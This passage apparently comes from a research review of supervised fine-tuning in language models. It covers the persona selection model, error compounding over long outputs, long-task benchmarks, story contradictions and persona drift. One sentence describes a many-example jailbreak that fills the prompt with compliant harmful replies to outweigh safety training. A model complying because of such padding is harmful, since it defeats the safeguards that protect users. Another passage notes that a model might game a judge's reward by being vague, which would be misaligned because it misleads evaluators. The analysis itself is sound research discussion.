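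Zhou and colleagues found that training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not improve its replies, as graded by ChatGPT. Later work has qualified the hypothesis. According to *EvoLM* (2025), Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance after SFT keeps rising with the number of examples, much as it does in pretraining. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what changes after pretraining is style, but argues that reasoning ability is less superficial.

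Part of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the word with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or small changes to the weights. On school mathematics problems, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 30% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones brought no substantial improvement. These results support Zhou and colleagues in that a little information produced most of the improvement, but correcting the remaining errors may take much more, which supports their critics. The tasks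 were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it is still an open question how much information is needed to specify a value.

These numbers also make the theory of imitation seem more relevant to practice. If fine-tuning only had to choose among the alternatives that 4,358 bits can specify, $\log|\Pi|$ would be about 3,000 instead of 78 billion, and a million demonstrations would limit the shortfall to about 2.4% of the maximum score. This is only suggestive, because ordinary SFT isn't confined to such a small set and no program that short reproduced an expert exactly.

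However, one of LIMA's findings fits the theory badly. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, yet ChatGPT rated its replies more highly. If the replies were improving because the model was matching its demonstrators more closely, its predictions should have improved too, as they did when Foster and colleagues trained their walking figure. The model seems to have learned something from the demonstrations other than how to write like Stack Exchange.

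### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest what that something might be, developing an idea they credit to earlier writers. To predict a novel or a forum argument, a model has to anticipate what particular people would say. Pretraining therefore gives it a repertoire of characters, or personas, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Under *the persona selection model*, each demonstration is evidence about who the assistant is, and training gives more weight to characters who would have written that reply.

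To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after pretraining, the assistant is four times as likely to be a flatterer as a frank adviser. A frank adviser would criticise a bad business plan 90% of the time and a flatterer 30% of the time, so each demonstration of criticism triples the odds of the frank adviser. Five demonstrations raise those odds from 1 to 4 to about 61 to 1. The model should now also be frank about bad poems and risky investments, as a frank adviser would be, even though none of the demonstrations mentioned them.

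Real models generalise in ways that are hard to explain without something like this. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identifies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining still control the same traits in the finished assistant, which suggests that later training adjusts existing traits instead of building new ones.

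The persona view partly answers the objection that too many motives fit the same demonstrations. Hardly any of the $2^{924}$ rules that could fit an incomplete set of examples about disclosing faults correspond to a character anyone has written about. But if an honest employee and an obedient one would give the same reply, demonstrating that reply doesn't change the relative odds that pretraining gave them.

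*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same. This gives a reason to expect general preferences, since a model that had taken on such a persona would have them. But the paper warns that developers may end up with an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers, which could value things nobody intended.

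The view is less encouraging about long-range consistency, because text in the conversation is also evidence about the assistant. In the invented example, a flatterer is seven times as likely as a frank adviser to praise a bad plan, so two lapses into flattery would bring odds of 61 to 1 in favor of the frank adviser down to about even. Marks and colleagues explain some attacks on safety training this way. An attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the examples outweigh what the model learned in training.

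The *persona selection model* is incomplete in at least one respect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters changes the assistant's own traits, even though a story about someone else is no direct evidence about the assistant. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model also leaves open whether longer and more intensive post-training makes models less like personas. If it does, the account should be most accurate for a pretrained model that has had only a brief round of SFT.

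### Doing better than the demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from, which should be impossible if SFT only copies. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models were trained from scratch, but with the same next-token loss that developers use in SFT.

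The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. At the normal temperature, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as its demonstrators do, so its expected score is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove that this imitator can't beat the best demonstrator if every demonstrator is equally represented in every position.

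Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose four players in ten find the right move in a position and the other six make six different blunders. A model that imitates these players at the normal temperature finds the right move 40% of the time, while one that picks the most popular move always finds it. In the games that Zhang and colleagues analysed, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions.

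The vote helps only if the demonstrators make different mistakes. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and in common positions those players' moves varied less than weaker players' moves did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that random errors don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one.

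The data therefore does set a ceiling, but that ceiling isn't always the level of the best demonstrator. If three in ten demonstrations flatter the user and the flattery depends on a single word choice, sampling at a low temperature would almost eliminate it. If seven in ten do, the same setting would make the model flatter almost every time. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

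## Whether errors grow with the length of the output

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model can match its demonstrator exactly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used a simpler calculation to draw a broader conclusion about all autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it.

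### LeCun's calculation

Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, this gives a 90% chance of a correct answer for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.005% for 10,000. For an even chance of a correct 10,000-token answer, $e$ would have to be about 0.00007. On a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun added the condition "assuming independence of errors" and concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In tweets reposted under the title *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), he accepts that training can make $e$ smaller but denies that it can eliminate the problem.

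Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in trained systems are independent and unrecoverable. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Independence matters less than this suggests. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the set of correct answers, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. By the chain rule of probability,

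$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

however the errors depend on each other. Exponential decay follows if $e_t$ never drops below some fixed level. If it keeps falling as the text goes on, the decay can be much slower. With $e_t = 0.1/t$, for example, the chance of a correct answer would be 47% at 1,000 tokens and still 37% at 10,000. So the important question is how the error rate changes along the output.

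Whether an error is recoverable depends partly on how the answer is graded. Suppose a model makes an error once in 1,000 tokens, and each token after an error has a 1 in 20 chance of correcting it. In the long run, the output contains an uncorrected error about 2% of the time. If only the final state counts, as with a program that has to pass its tests, the model succeeds about 98% of the time at any length. If every token counts, as in a long string of digits, later corrections don't help, and the chance of success is still LeCun's 37%.

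Under LeCun's definition, a mistake that the model can still repair doesn't take the output outside the set of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards $e$. This makes the formula compatible with self-correction, but $e$ becomes the rate of irreparable mistakes, which is harder to measure and could be far lower than the rate of visible ones.

### Decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens as equally important. They cite research in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and they put the usual range at 5% to 10%. These key tokens include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. Grammar and nearby text largely determine the rest. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their formula is

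$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each token, and any error makes the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer will be correct 37% of the time. If the model can err only on 50 key tokens, at the same rate, the answer will be correct 95% of the time.

Much of that improvement comes from assuming that the other 950 tokens contain no errors and that the 50 key tokens are no harder than average. If the model still makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens, but always on key tokens, the error rate on those tokens is 2% and the chance of a correct answer is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves describe $e_{\text{key}}$ as large. Their reply therefore works best if most of the counted mistakes are harmless, such as a clumsy synonym.

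Reliability also decays exponentially if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. If 5% of tokens are decisive at every length, with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of success is 61% at 10,000 tokens and 0.7% at 100,000. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of decisions, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical choices. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of the length $n$, reliability falls only as a power of $n$, and if $k$ levels off, reliability does too. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on a single benchmark. The 9% figure is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show that the number of decisions grows slowly.

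The number of decisions that test a model's values may depend more on the situation than on the length of the output. If an assistant has already advised against signing a lease, explaining why at greater length gives it few new chances to get the advice wrong. In a 40-turn negotiation, it could concede something it shouldn't at every turn.

Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that errors cluster. After a mistake on a key token, the model continues with fluent text that is consistent with the mistake, so counting every later wrong sentence would exaggerate the number of separate failures. As evidence that such mistakes vary between attempts, they cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems when researchers sampled several solutions and took the most common answer. This method helps a developer who can run several attempts, but it doesn't make a single long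 output more reliable.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also ties the outcome to how tokens depend on each other. The accumulated error has an upper bound if each token depends mainly on its near neighbours, and a lower bound if distant tokens depend on each other, although an infallible checker that steps in at intervals can reduce the error. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence and free-form writing as an example of long-range dependence. The code example is debatable, since a function call can depend on a definition thousands of lines away, but code does have checkers.

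### When the model cannot match its demonstrator

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model cannot represent the expert, which theorists call misspecification. This is likely when a small model learns from a much larger one.

Like Foster and colleagues, they measure error with the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, and they look for a guarantee of the form

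$$D^2(\text{trained}, \text{expert}) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \text{expert}) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

The sampling error disappears as the number of demonstrations grows. The minimum is the error of the best available model, which more data cannot remove. $C$ is the factor by which training may multiply this error. If $C$ is a small constant, training does not amplify the error more for longer outputs.

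With the ordinary next-token loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to length. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in some cases the best model's squared distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, but the trained model's is at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of tokens. If $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the trained model's squared distance is at least on the order of 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.1 for 1,000.

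One of their proofs uses only two candidate models and is easy to recast as a choice between chatbots. In the chatbot version, one prompt in 1,000 is in Welsh, 7 in 100 ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and the expert always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

- Model A matches the expert on everything except Welsh, where it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 0.5.
- Model B matches the expert on everything except verdicts, where its first word is wrong one time in five.

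Model A is clearly better than model B, because A gives a wrong reply to 0.1% of prompts and B to 1.4%. Training still selects B if each reply has 100 tokens. A's loss on a Welsh reply is then 0.69 per token, or 69 in total, which adds 0.069 to its average over all prompts. B's loss on a verdict is only 0.22, which adds 0.016. Training would select A if replies had fewer than 23 tokens.

The selection changes because a spoiled reply counts as one failure at any length, while the log loss grows by 0.69 with each token. The longer the replies, the worse a competing model can be and still have the lower loss. In the original example, the share of prompts that B mishandles could rise with reply length, reaching 69% at 1,000 tokens. B would then be wrong on about 14% of all prompts, 139 times as many as A, and training would still select it.

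In this example, B makes its mistake on the first word and follows the expert for the rest of its reply, so its errors do not build up as it writes. Length causes the problem during training, by changing which model has the lowest loss. This mechanism differs from the ones LeCun, Ross and Bagnell describe, and training the model on its own text would not necessarily help.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much changing the loss can help. The limit applies to any method that fits one position at a time, using the expert's behaviour up to that position and the model's own earlier choices. Such methods include those that minimise a loss summed over tokens, and even some that query the expert during training. In the worst case, their error is the unavoidable error multiplied by a factor proportional to the output's length, even with unlimited data.

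That theorem has limited practical importance. It applies to models with separate parameters at each position, which transformers don't have. The unavoidable error in the proof is also only $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens, that is less than $10^{-30}$, which is negligible even when multiplied by 100. Rohatgi and colleagues point out this weakness. The example with two chatbots doesn't have it, but that example applies only to log loss.

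A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator can in principle keep $C$ constant. It compares models in pairs, using the probability of each whole demonstration, and limits how much any one demonstration can count. Per 1,000 prompts in the chatbot example, the single Welsh prompt counts at most 1 against model A. The 70 verdicts count about 0.056 each against model B, or 3.9 in total, so the method selects A.

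The method is impractical to compute for a large network because it has to find a model that does well against every possible alternative. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that other methods face computational limits too. They study simple models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. If a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant, or even close to constant, for all such models. The proof doesn't rule out smaller improvements, such as a factor that grows with the square root of length. It also doesn't apply when the learner sees the expert's full probabilities, as a student model can in distillation.

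These are worst-case theorems, so they show that errors can grow with length when a model can't match its demonstrator, but not how often this happens. The growth also depends on the size of the unavoidable error, which may be very small for a strong model learning to write routine business letters.

### Drift in generated text

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found signs of drift by comparing how uncertain models were when reading human text and when continuing their own. A model that perfectly reproduced human text would be equally uncertain in both cases. The paper expressed uncertainty as the number of equally likely options that would make the next word as hard to predict. For GPT-2, it was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own long outputs. For another transformer, trained on a different collection of text,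 it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the comparison with much larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, but their uncertainty on their own text rose.

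Larger models did little better on prose. In the trends that Cao and colleagues fitted, making a model ten times as large shrinks the gap by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on code. The researchers suggest that rare words and ideas cause the drift. A model has to assign some probability to things it has seen only once in training, and when it chooses one of them, it has had little training on what should follow. More training data covers some of these cases but adds new ones, and prose has more of them than code.

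The drift is easy to remedy, so it is weaker evidence for LeCun's side than it looks. It appeared in pretrained models that chose tokens strictly according to their probabilities. Slightly lowering the sampling temperature reduced the uncertainty, and so did instruction tuning, which left the largest models with too little. Both remedies also made the output less varied. Cao and colleagues did not separate the effect of SFT from that of anything else the developers did in instruction tuning. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of correctness, because a model can be completely confident and still be wrong.

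*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests exposure bias more directly, using a 4-billion-parameter student model fine-tuned on reasoning by much larger teacher models. It compares the student's predictions after part of a teacher's solution with its predictions after part of its own. The difference, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), grew steadily with length.

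This confirms that the student's conditions grow less like those it trained in, but not that the change causes mistakes. Two correct solutions that take different routes would also lead to different predictions, and the difference would probably grow as the routes separated. The teacher's predictions diverged in the same way when it had to continue the student's text.

The proposed remedy has the student write a solution while the teacher monitors it. When the solution strays too far, the method returns to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. It then attaches the correction to the student's flawed text, so the demonstration includes both a mistake and a recovery. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations improved performance on reasoning tasks by roughly 3% on average. That is a modest gain if exposure bias routinely ruins long solutions, although another remedy might achieve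 more.

### Accuracy on long tasks

Tasks with a single correct output allow a more direct test of LeCun's formula. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on six kinds of task that require following a set procedure, with outputs of roughly 500, 2,000 and up to 8,000 tokens. Average scores fell sharply as outputs got longer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, went from 94.8 to 83.4 to 38.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 89.2 to 79.4 to 54.0.

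The averages mix different tasks and scoring methods, so it is better to look at one task. In Path Traversal, a model reads a list of connections between cities and writes out the route from one city to another. Each city has only one outgoing connection, so the model never has to search. Only a completely correct route counts. The last column shows the score predicted for the longest outputs from the score on the shortest ones, assuming a constant error rate.

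| Model | About 500 tokens | About 2,000 tokens | About 5,800 tokens | Predicted for 5,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 77% | 34% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 95% | 90% | 31% | 55% |

The pattern varied by model, with GPT-4o doing far worse than a constant error rate predicts and Gemini doing somewhat better. The predictions are rough because there were only 100 tasks at each length and the best models failed just two or three of the short ones.

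Ye and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier mistakes caused the decline. They divided the correct output into four parts and asked models to produce each part given the correct text of all the earlier ones. The models still did worse on the later parts, so earlier mistakes can't explain the decline. Something about the longer text made the task harder, perhaps because the models had to find the right connection again among more material. Exposure bias may add to the problem, but removing it would not have made these models reliable.

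*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent pattern with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did repetitive tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They had to work without a calculator, code interpreter or other tools.

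A constant error rate per step failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. In every case, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped faster than a constant rate would allow. The drop came at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task. Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $\beta_0$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the effective rate grows with each extra step. For illustration, take $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.03$. The chance of a perfect answer is 81% for 50 steps and 15% for 100. With $\alpha = 1$, which gives a constant rate, it would be 95% and 90%.

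The data support the conclusion that these models became less reliable per step as the task got longer, but not this exact formula, because other curves with a similar drop fitted about as well. A mix of easy and hard problems can't explain the drop in reliability. With a mix, models fail the hard problems early and the easy ones remain, so accuracy falls more slowly than it would with a constant error rate.

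LeCun's formula therefore overestimates accuracy on these tasks, but the results do not establish that mistakes cause further mistakes. In the letter task, the correct letter at one position doesn't depend on the answer at any other, so an early error does not make later answers wrong. A model might instead lose its place in a long string. Hou and colleagues do not determine the cause. They also excluded writing a short program, which is the obvious way to do such a task.

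### Long tasks by trained agents

The best-known evidence against LeCun's conclusion comes from agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 nearly two hours. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 14.5 hours.

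If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, these horizons would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 56% of one-hour tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 5%. The horizons are also growing faster than before. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* compares the current tenfold annual growth with growth of about threefold a year before 2024.

METR has had trouble measuring models as they improve. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the expanded set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The 14.5-hour estimate is therefore imprecise, and even stronger models have come out since.

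Hours of human work don't measure output length directly, but long tasks do require long outputs. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and code during a task and succeeds half the time. Under LeCun's formula, its rate of irreparable mistakes could then be no higher than about one in 290,000 tokens. Agents probably achieve such a low rate by repairing errors as well as avoiding them, since they can run a test, read the error message and try again.

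These agents still generate one token at a time, so their success refutes the claim that autoregressive models are bound to fail on long tasks without a major redesign. The narrower claim that imitation alone leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes could still be true, because the agents were also trained with a great deal of RL, which could reward them for recovering from errors. The failures that Hou and colleagues found can't be attributed to SFT alone either, because those models were also trained with RL.

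The Path Traversal results are a better test of imitation. DeepSeek produced the last model in the table by fine-tuning a Llama model on outputs from R1, and did not train it with RL. At around 2,000 tokens, it found 90% of the routes, while Llama 3.3 70B found 1%. It wrote out its reasoning first, which made its outputs longer and, by LeCun's formula, should have made them less reliable. Supervised training can evidently extend the length over which a model stays accurate, at least when the demonstrations come from a model that learned through RL to work through long problems.

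## How consistent fine-tuned models are in long texts and conversations

Unlike a route between two cities, a story or conversation has many acceptable answers, so evaluators check whether the text is consistent with itself and with the role described in the prompt. Models often fail both checks. It is hard to tell whether imitation causes these failures, because most of the models tested had been trained with RL as well as SFT, and few studies compare training methods.

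### Contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Generation prompts give only a minimal plot, continuation prompts give the opening, expansion prompts give a fairly complete outline, and completion prompts give the beginning and the end.

OpenAI's o4-mini then acts as a checker. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. There are 19 types of error in five categories:

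- Factual detail, such as a man whose eyes are blue in one scene and emerald in another.
- Timeline and plot, such as a box of donated books labelled 1983 that a character remembers her grandmother giving away in the 1970s.
- World-building, such as a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone.
- Characterisation, such as a very shy pupil who suddenly boasts to the whole class.
- Narrative and style, such as a switch from third person to first within a paragraph.

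GPT-5 did best, with 0.11 detected contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one contradiction for every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, or about one for every three stories. The weakest models had more than 3 per 10,000 words but wrote much shorter stories. Most models did worst on generation prompts, where they had to generate most of the details they later had to keep consistent. Factual and timeline errors were the most common, and in Claude's stories they outnumbered characterisation errors by about 20 to 1.

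These rates depend on the checker's accuracy. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it performs equally well on natural errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional novelists each found fewer than one in five planted errors. But some of the checker's reports are doubtful, including two that Li and colleagues print as examples. In one, a narrator who began hitchhiking ten years before the millennium later says he has been doing it for about six years, which would be correct if the scene takes place in 1996. In the other, an opera house is in ruins in one passage and full of life in another, but the second passage could be a memory.

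Longer stories contained more contradictions, roughly in proportion to their length. The number would have grown faster if every pair of statements were equally likely to conflict, because a story twice as long has about four times as many pairs.

The positions of the errors also don't suggest that each mistake makes the next more likely, which should put more of the contradictions near the end of the story. If every pair of statements were equally likely to clash, the second statement in a contradiction would come two-thirds of the way through on average. Li and colleagues describe contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60% of the way through, and for six of the seven error types they analyse, the average is between 34% and 49%. The statement being contradicted usually comes about a fifth of the way in. However, the checker may overlook late contradictions, which would produce the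 same pattern.

### Longer stories with fewer errors per word

The models in ConStory-Bench chose their own lengths, and some stopped far short of the target. *ConWriter*, by a different team (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), made models write at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words from the same prompts. Seven of the nine models tested had fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000. The rate fell from 1.39 to 0.41 errors per 10,000 words for Grok 4 Fast, and from 0.31 to 0.20 for GPT-5. It rose for Qwen3.5-Plus and for GPT-5.4 nano, which had no detected errors in its 3,000-word stories.

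Each of these rates comes from only 20 stories, so it may be based on very few errors. GPT-5's fall in error rate, for example, is based on about two contradictions in the short stories and five in the long ones. Pooling the nine models gives a steadier estimate. The totals, calculated from the published rates, are about 36 contradictions in 180 short stories and about 68 in 180 long ones. The long stories were 3.6 times as long, so the number of contradictions grew more slowly than the length of the text.

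That is hard to explain if errors compound, but it isn't a clean test of one long rollout. Where the team recorded costs, getting a story to the required length took an average of 10 to 27 model calls, so the models probably wrote each story in parts. A long story may also spend more words on each event instead of introducing new facts that could contradict each other.

The team's main aim was to reduce errors without training. Their system, also called ConWriter, writes one scene at a time and keeps a record of events, characters and unresolved plot threads. It checks each new scene against the record and rewrites sentences that conflict with it. At 12,000 words, the system roughly halved the error rate for three models. With GPT-5, it worked at 3,000 words but not reliably at 6,000 or 12,000, because the model sometimes left reported errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required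 length. In a separate test on short stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record of events raised the error rate from 0.13 to 0.75.

A model that writes more consistently when its software supplies the relevant facts can evidently stay consistent with them. At least part of its difficulty is finding them again among thousands of words, as Ye and colleagues' results on Path Traversal also suggest. A contradiction late in a long text is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a disposition to be consistent. This doesn't rule out SFT as a cause, because a different architecture, longer training examples or RL might improve retrieval. The system that supplies the facts uses about 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct generation.

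Uncertainty may also contribute to contradictions. Li and colleagues measured next-token entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, in stories by two Qwen models. Entropy was higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole, by 12% for one model and 19% for the other. They conclude that the models make wrong choices when they are uncertain. However, names, dates and eye colours are hard to predict even when they are correct, and those are the details most likely to contradict each other. A fairer test would compare contradictory passages with correct details of the same kind.

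### Do models trained to reason write more consistently?

ConStory-Bench does not include both an SFT-only and an RL-trained version of any model. Its closest comparisons are between three pairs of related models. In each pair, developers trained one model to reason at length before answering, which usually involves extra RL.

| Model family | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1.45 | 0.56 |
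| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 2.42 | 3.42 |

The figures are contradictions per 10,000 words. Both Qwen reasoning models did much better than their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because they could plan the story first, but DeepSeek's R1 did worse than V3. The ordinary versions also had some RL, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of SFT even if the results had been uniform.

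RL on long writing doesn't guarantee consistency either. LongWriter-Zero, trained with RL to produce very long texts, averaged more than 13,000 words per story and 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words. That rate is respectable for the length, but several general-purpose models had lower rates in stories of 5,000 to 9,000 words.

### Keeping up a role in conversation

A story can contradict itself about a minor detail without changing how the model behaves. Conversations can test stable dispositions more directly, because the prompt can give the model a role and the evaluator can check whether the model keeps to it. Researchers call the gradual loss of an assigned role persona drift.

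In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied models that play a partner in casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient talking to a therapist. Each model received a written persona, and a larger Llama model judged its lines in conversations of 10 to 60 lines.

They measured consistency in three ways. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that agree with the persona. If $P$ is the persona, $r_t$ is the model's line at turn $t$, and the judge's verdict $J$ is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, then

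$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines:

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the metric takes the minimum, a line fails if it clashes with even one earlier line. For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona. The model answers them in character at each point in the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

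A model can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. In casual conversation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. In one conversation, for example, the persona was Ethan, a sustainability coordinator at a brewery who had grown up in Wisconsin, but in his first line Ethan said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. When asked about a difficult mission, he described rappelling down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. His answer fit his first line but contradicted the persona, much as Schulman described chatbots continuing an earlier falsehood.

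In another conversation, the model played a woman from West Virginia talking to someone who loved the parks around Duluth, Minnesota. It soon began repeating its partner's sentences about Duluth word for word, as if the woman lived there too. The model drifted by copying its input, which is an easy way to predict the next token once a conversation has become repetitive.

### Reinforcement learning for consistency

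Abdulhai and colleagues then trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 39,000 lines of dialogue that Llama and two other small models had generated. They trained one with SFT, another with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses labelled good or bad, and the third with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The PPO copy also generated new dialogues as it trained. PPO produced higher prompt-to-line consistency in all three roles than SFT, KTO or prompting the original model without further training.

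The table compares the original Llama's score with the average for the three models that generated the dialogues. The last column gives PPO's relative increase over the original model in new conversations.

| Role | Original Llama | Average of the three models | Increase with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 0.62 | 0.82 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.69 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.73 | 37.6% |

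The paper's summary describes the result as a cut of over 55% in inconsistency, which is not the same as an increase in the consistency score. If a score of 0.62 rose by 58.5%, it would reach 0.98, and nearly all the measured inconsistency would be gone.

This is good evidence that RL can make a small model keep to a role, and the improvement lasted as conversations got longer. The comparison between RL and SFT is lopsided, though, because the PPO reward was the prompt-to-line score itself, from the same kind of judge that later measured the results. SFT did not use that score and trained the model to reproduce all the dialogues, including lines that broke character. In the student role, a model that perfectly imitated the three models would have scored about 0.69, worse than Llama's score before any training.

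A fairer test would apply SFT only after removing the inconsistent lines, or to the best of several candidate lines as picked by the judge. That would give both methods the same information about which lines were good. PPO might still do better, since it trains on the model's own continuations, but the margin would be stronger evidence of a difference between the training methods.

A model could also raise its reward by being vague, because the judge sees each line without the surrounding conversation, and a general remark about loving nature fits almost any persona. The judge's verdicts agreed with people's on 75% to 90% of lines, depending on the role, and a small human evaluation of ten dialogues supported the improvement. These checks make it less likely that the improvement came only from vagueness. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may still penalise reasonable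 changes of mind, which might be expected of a person in therapy.

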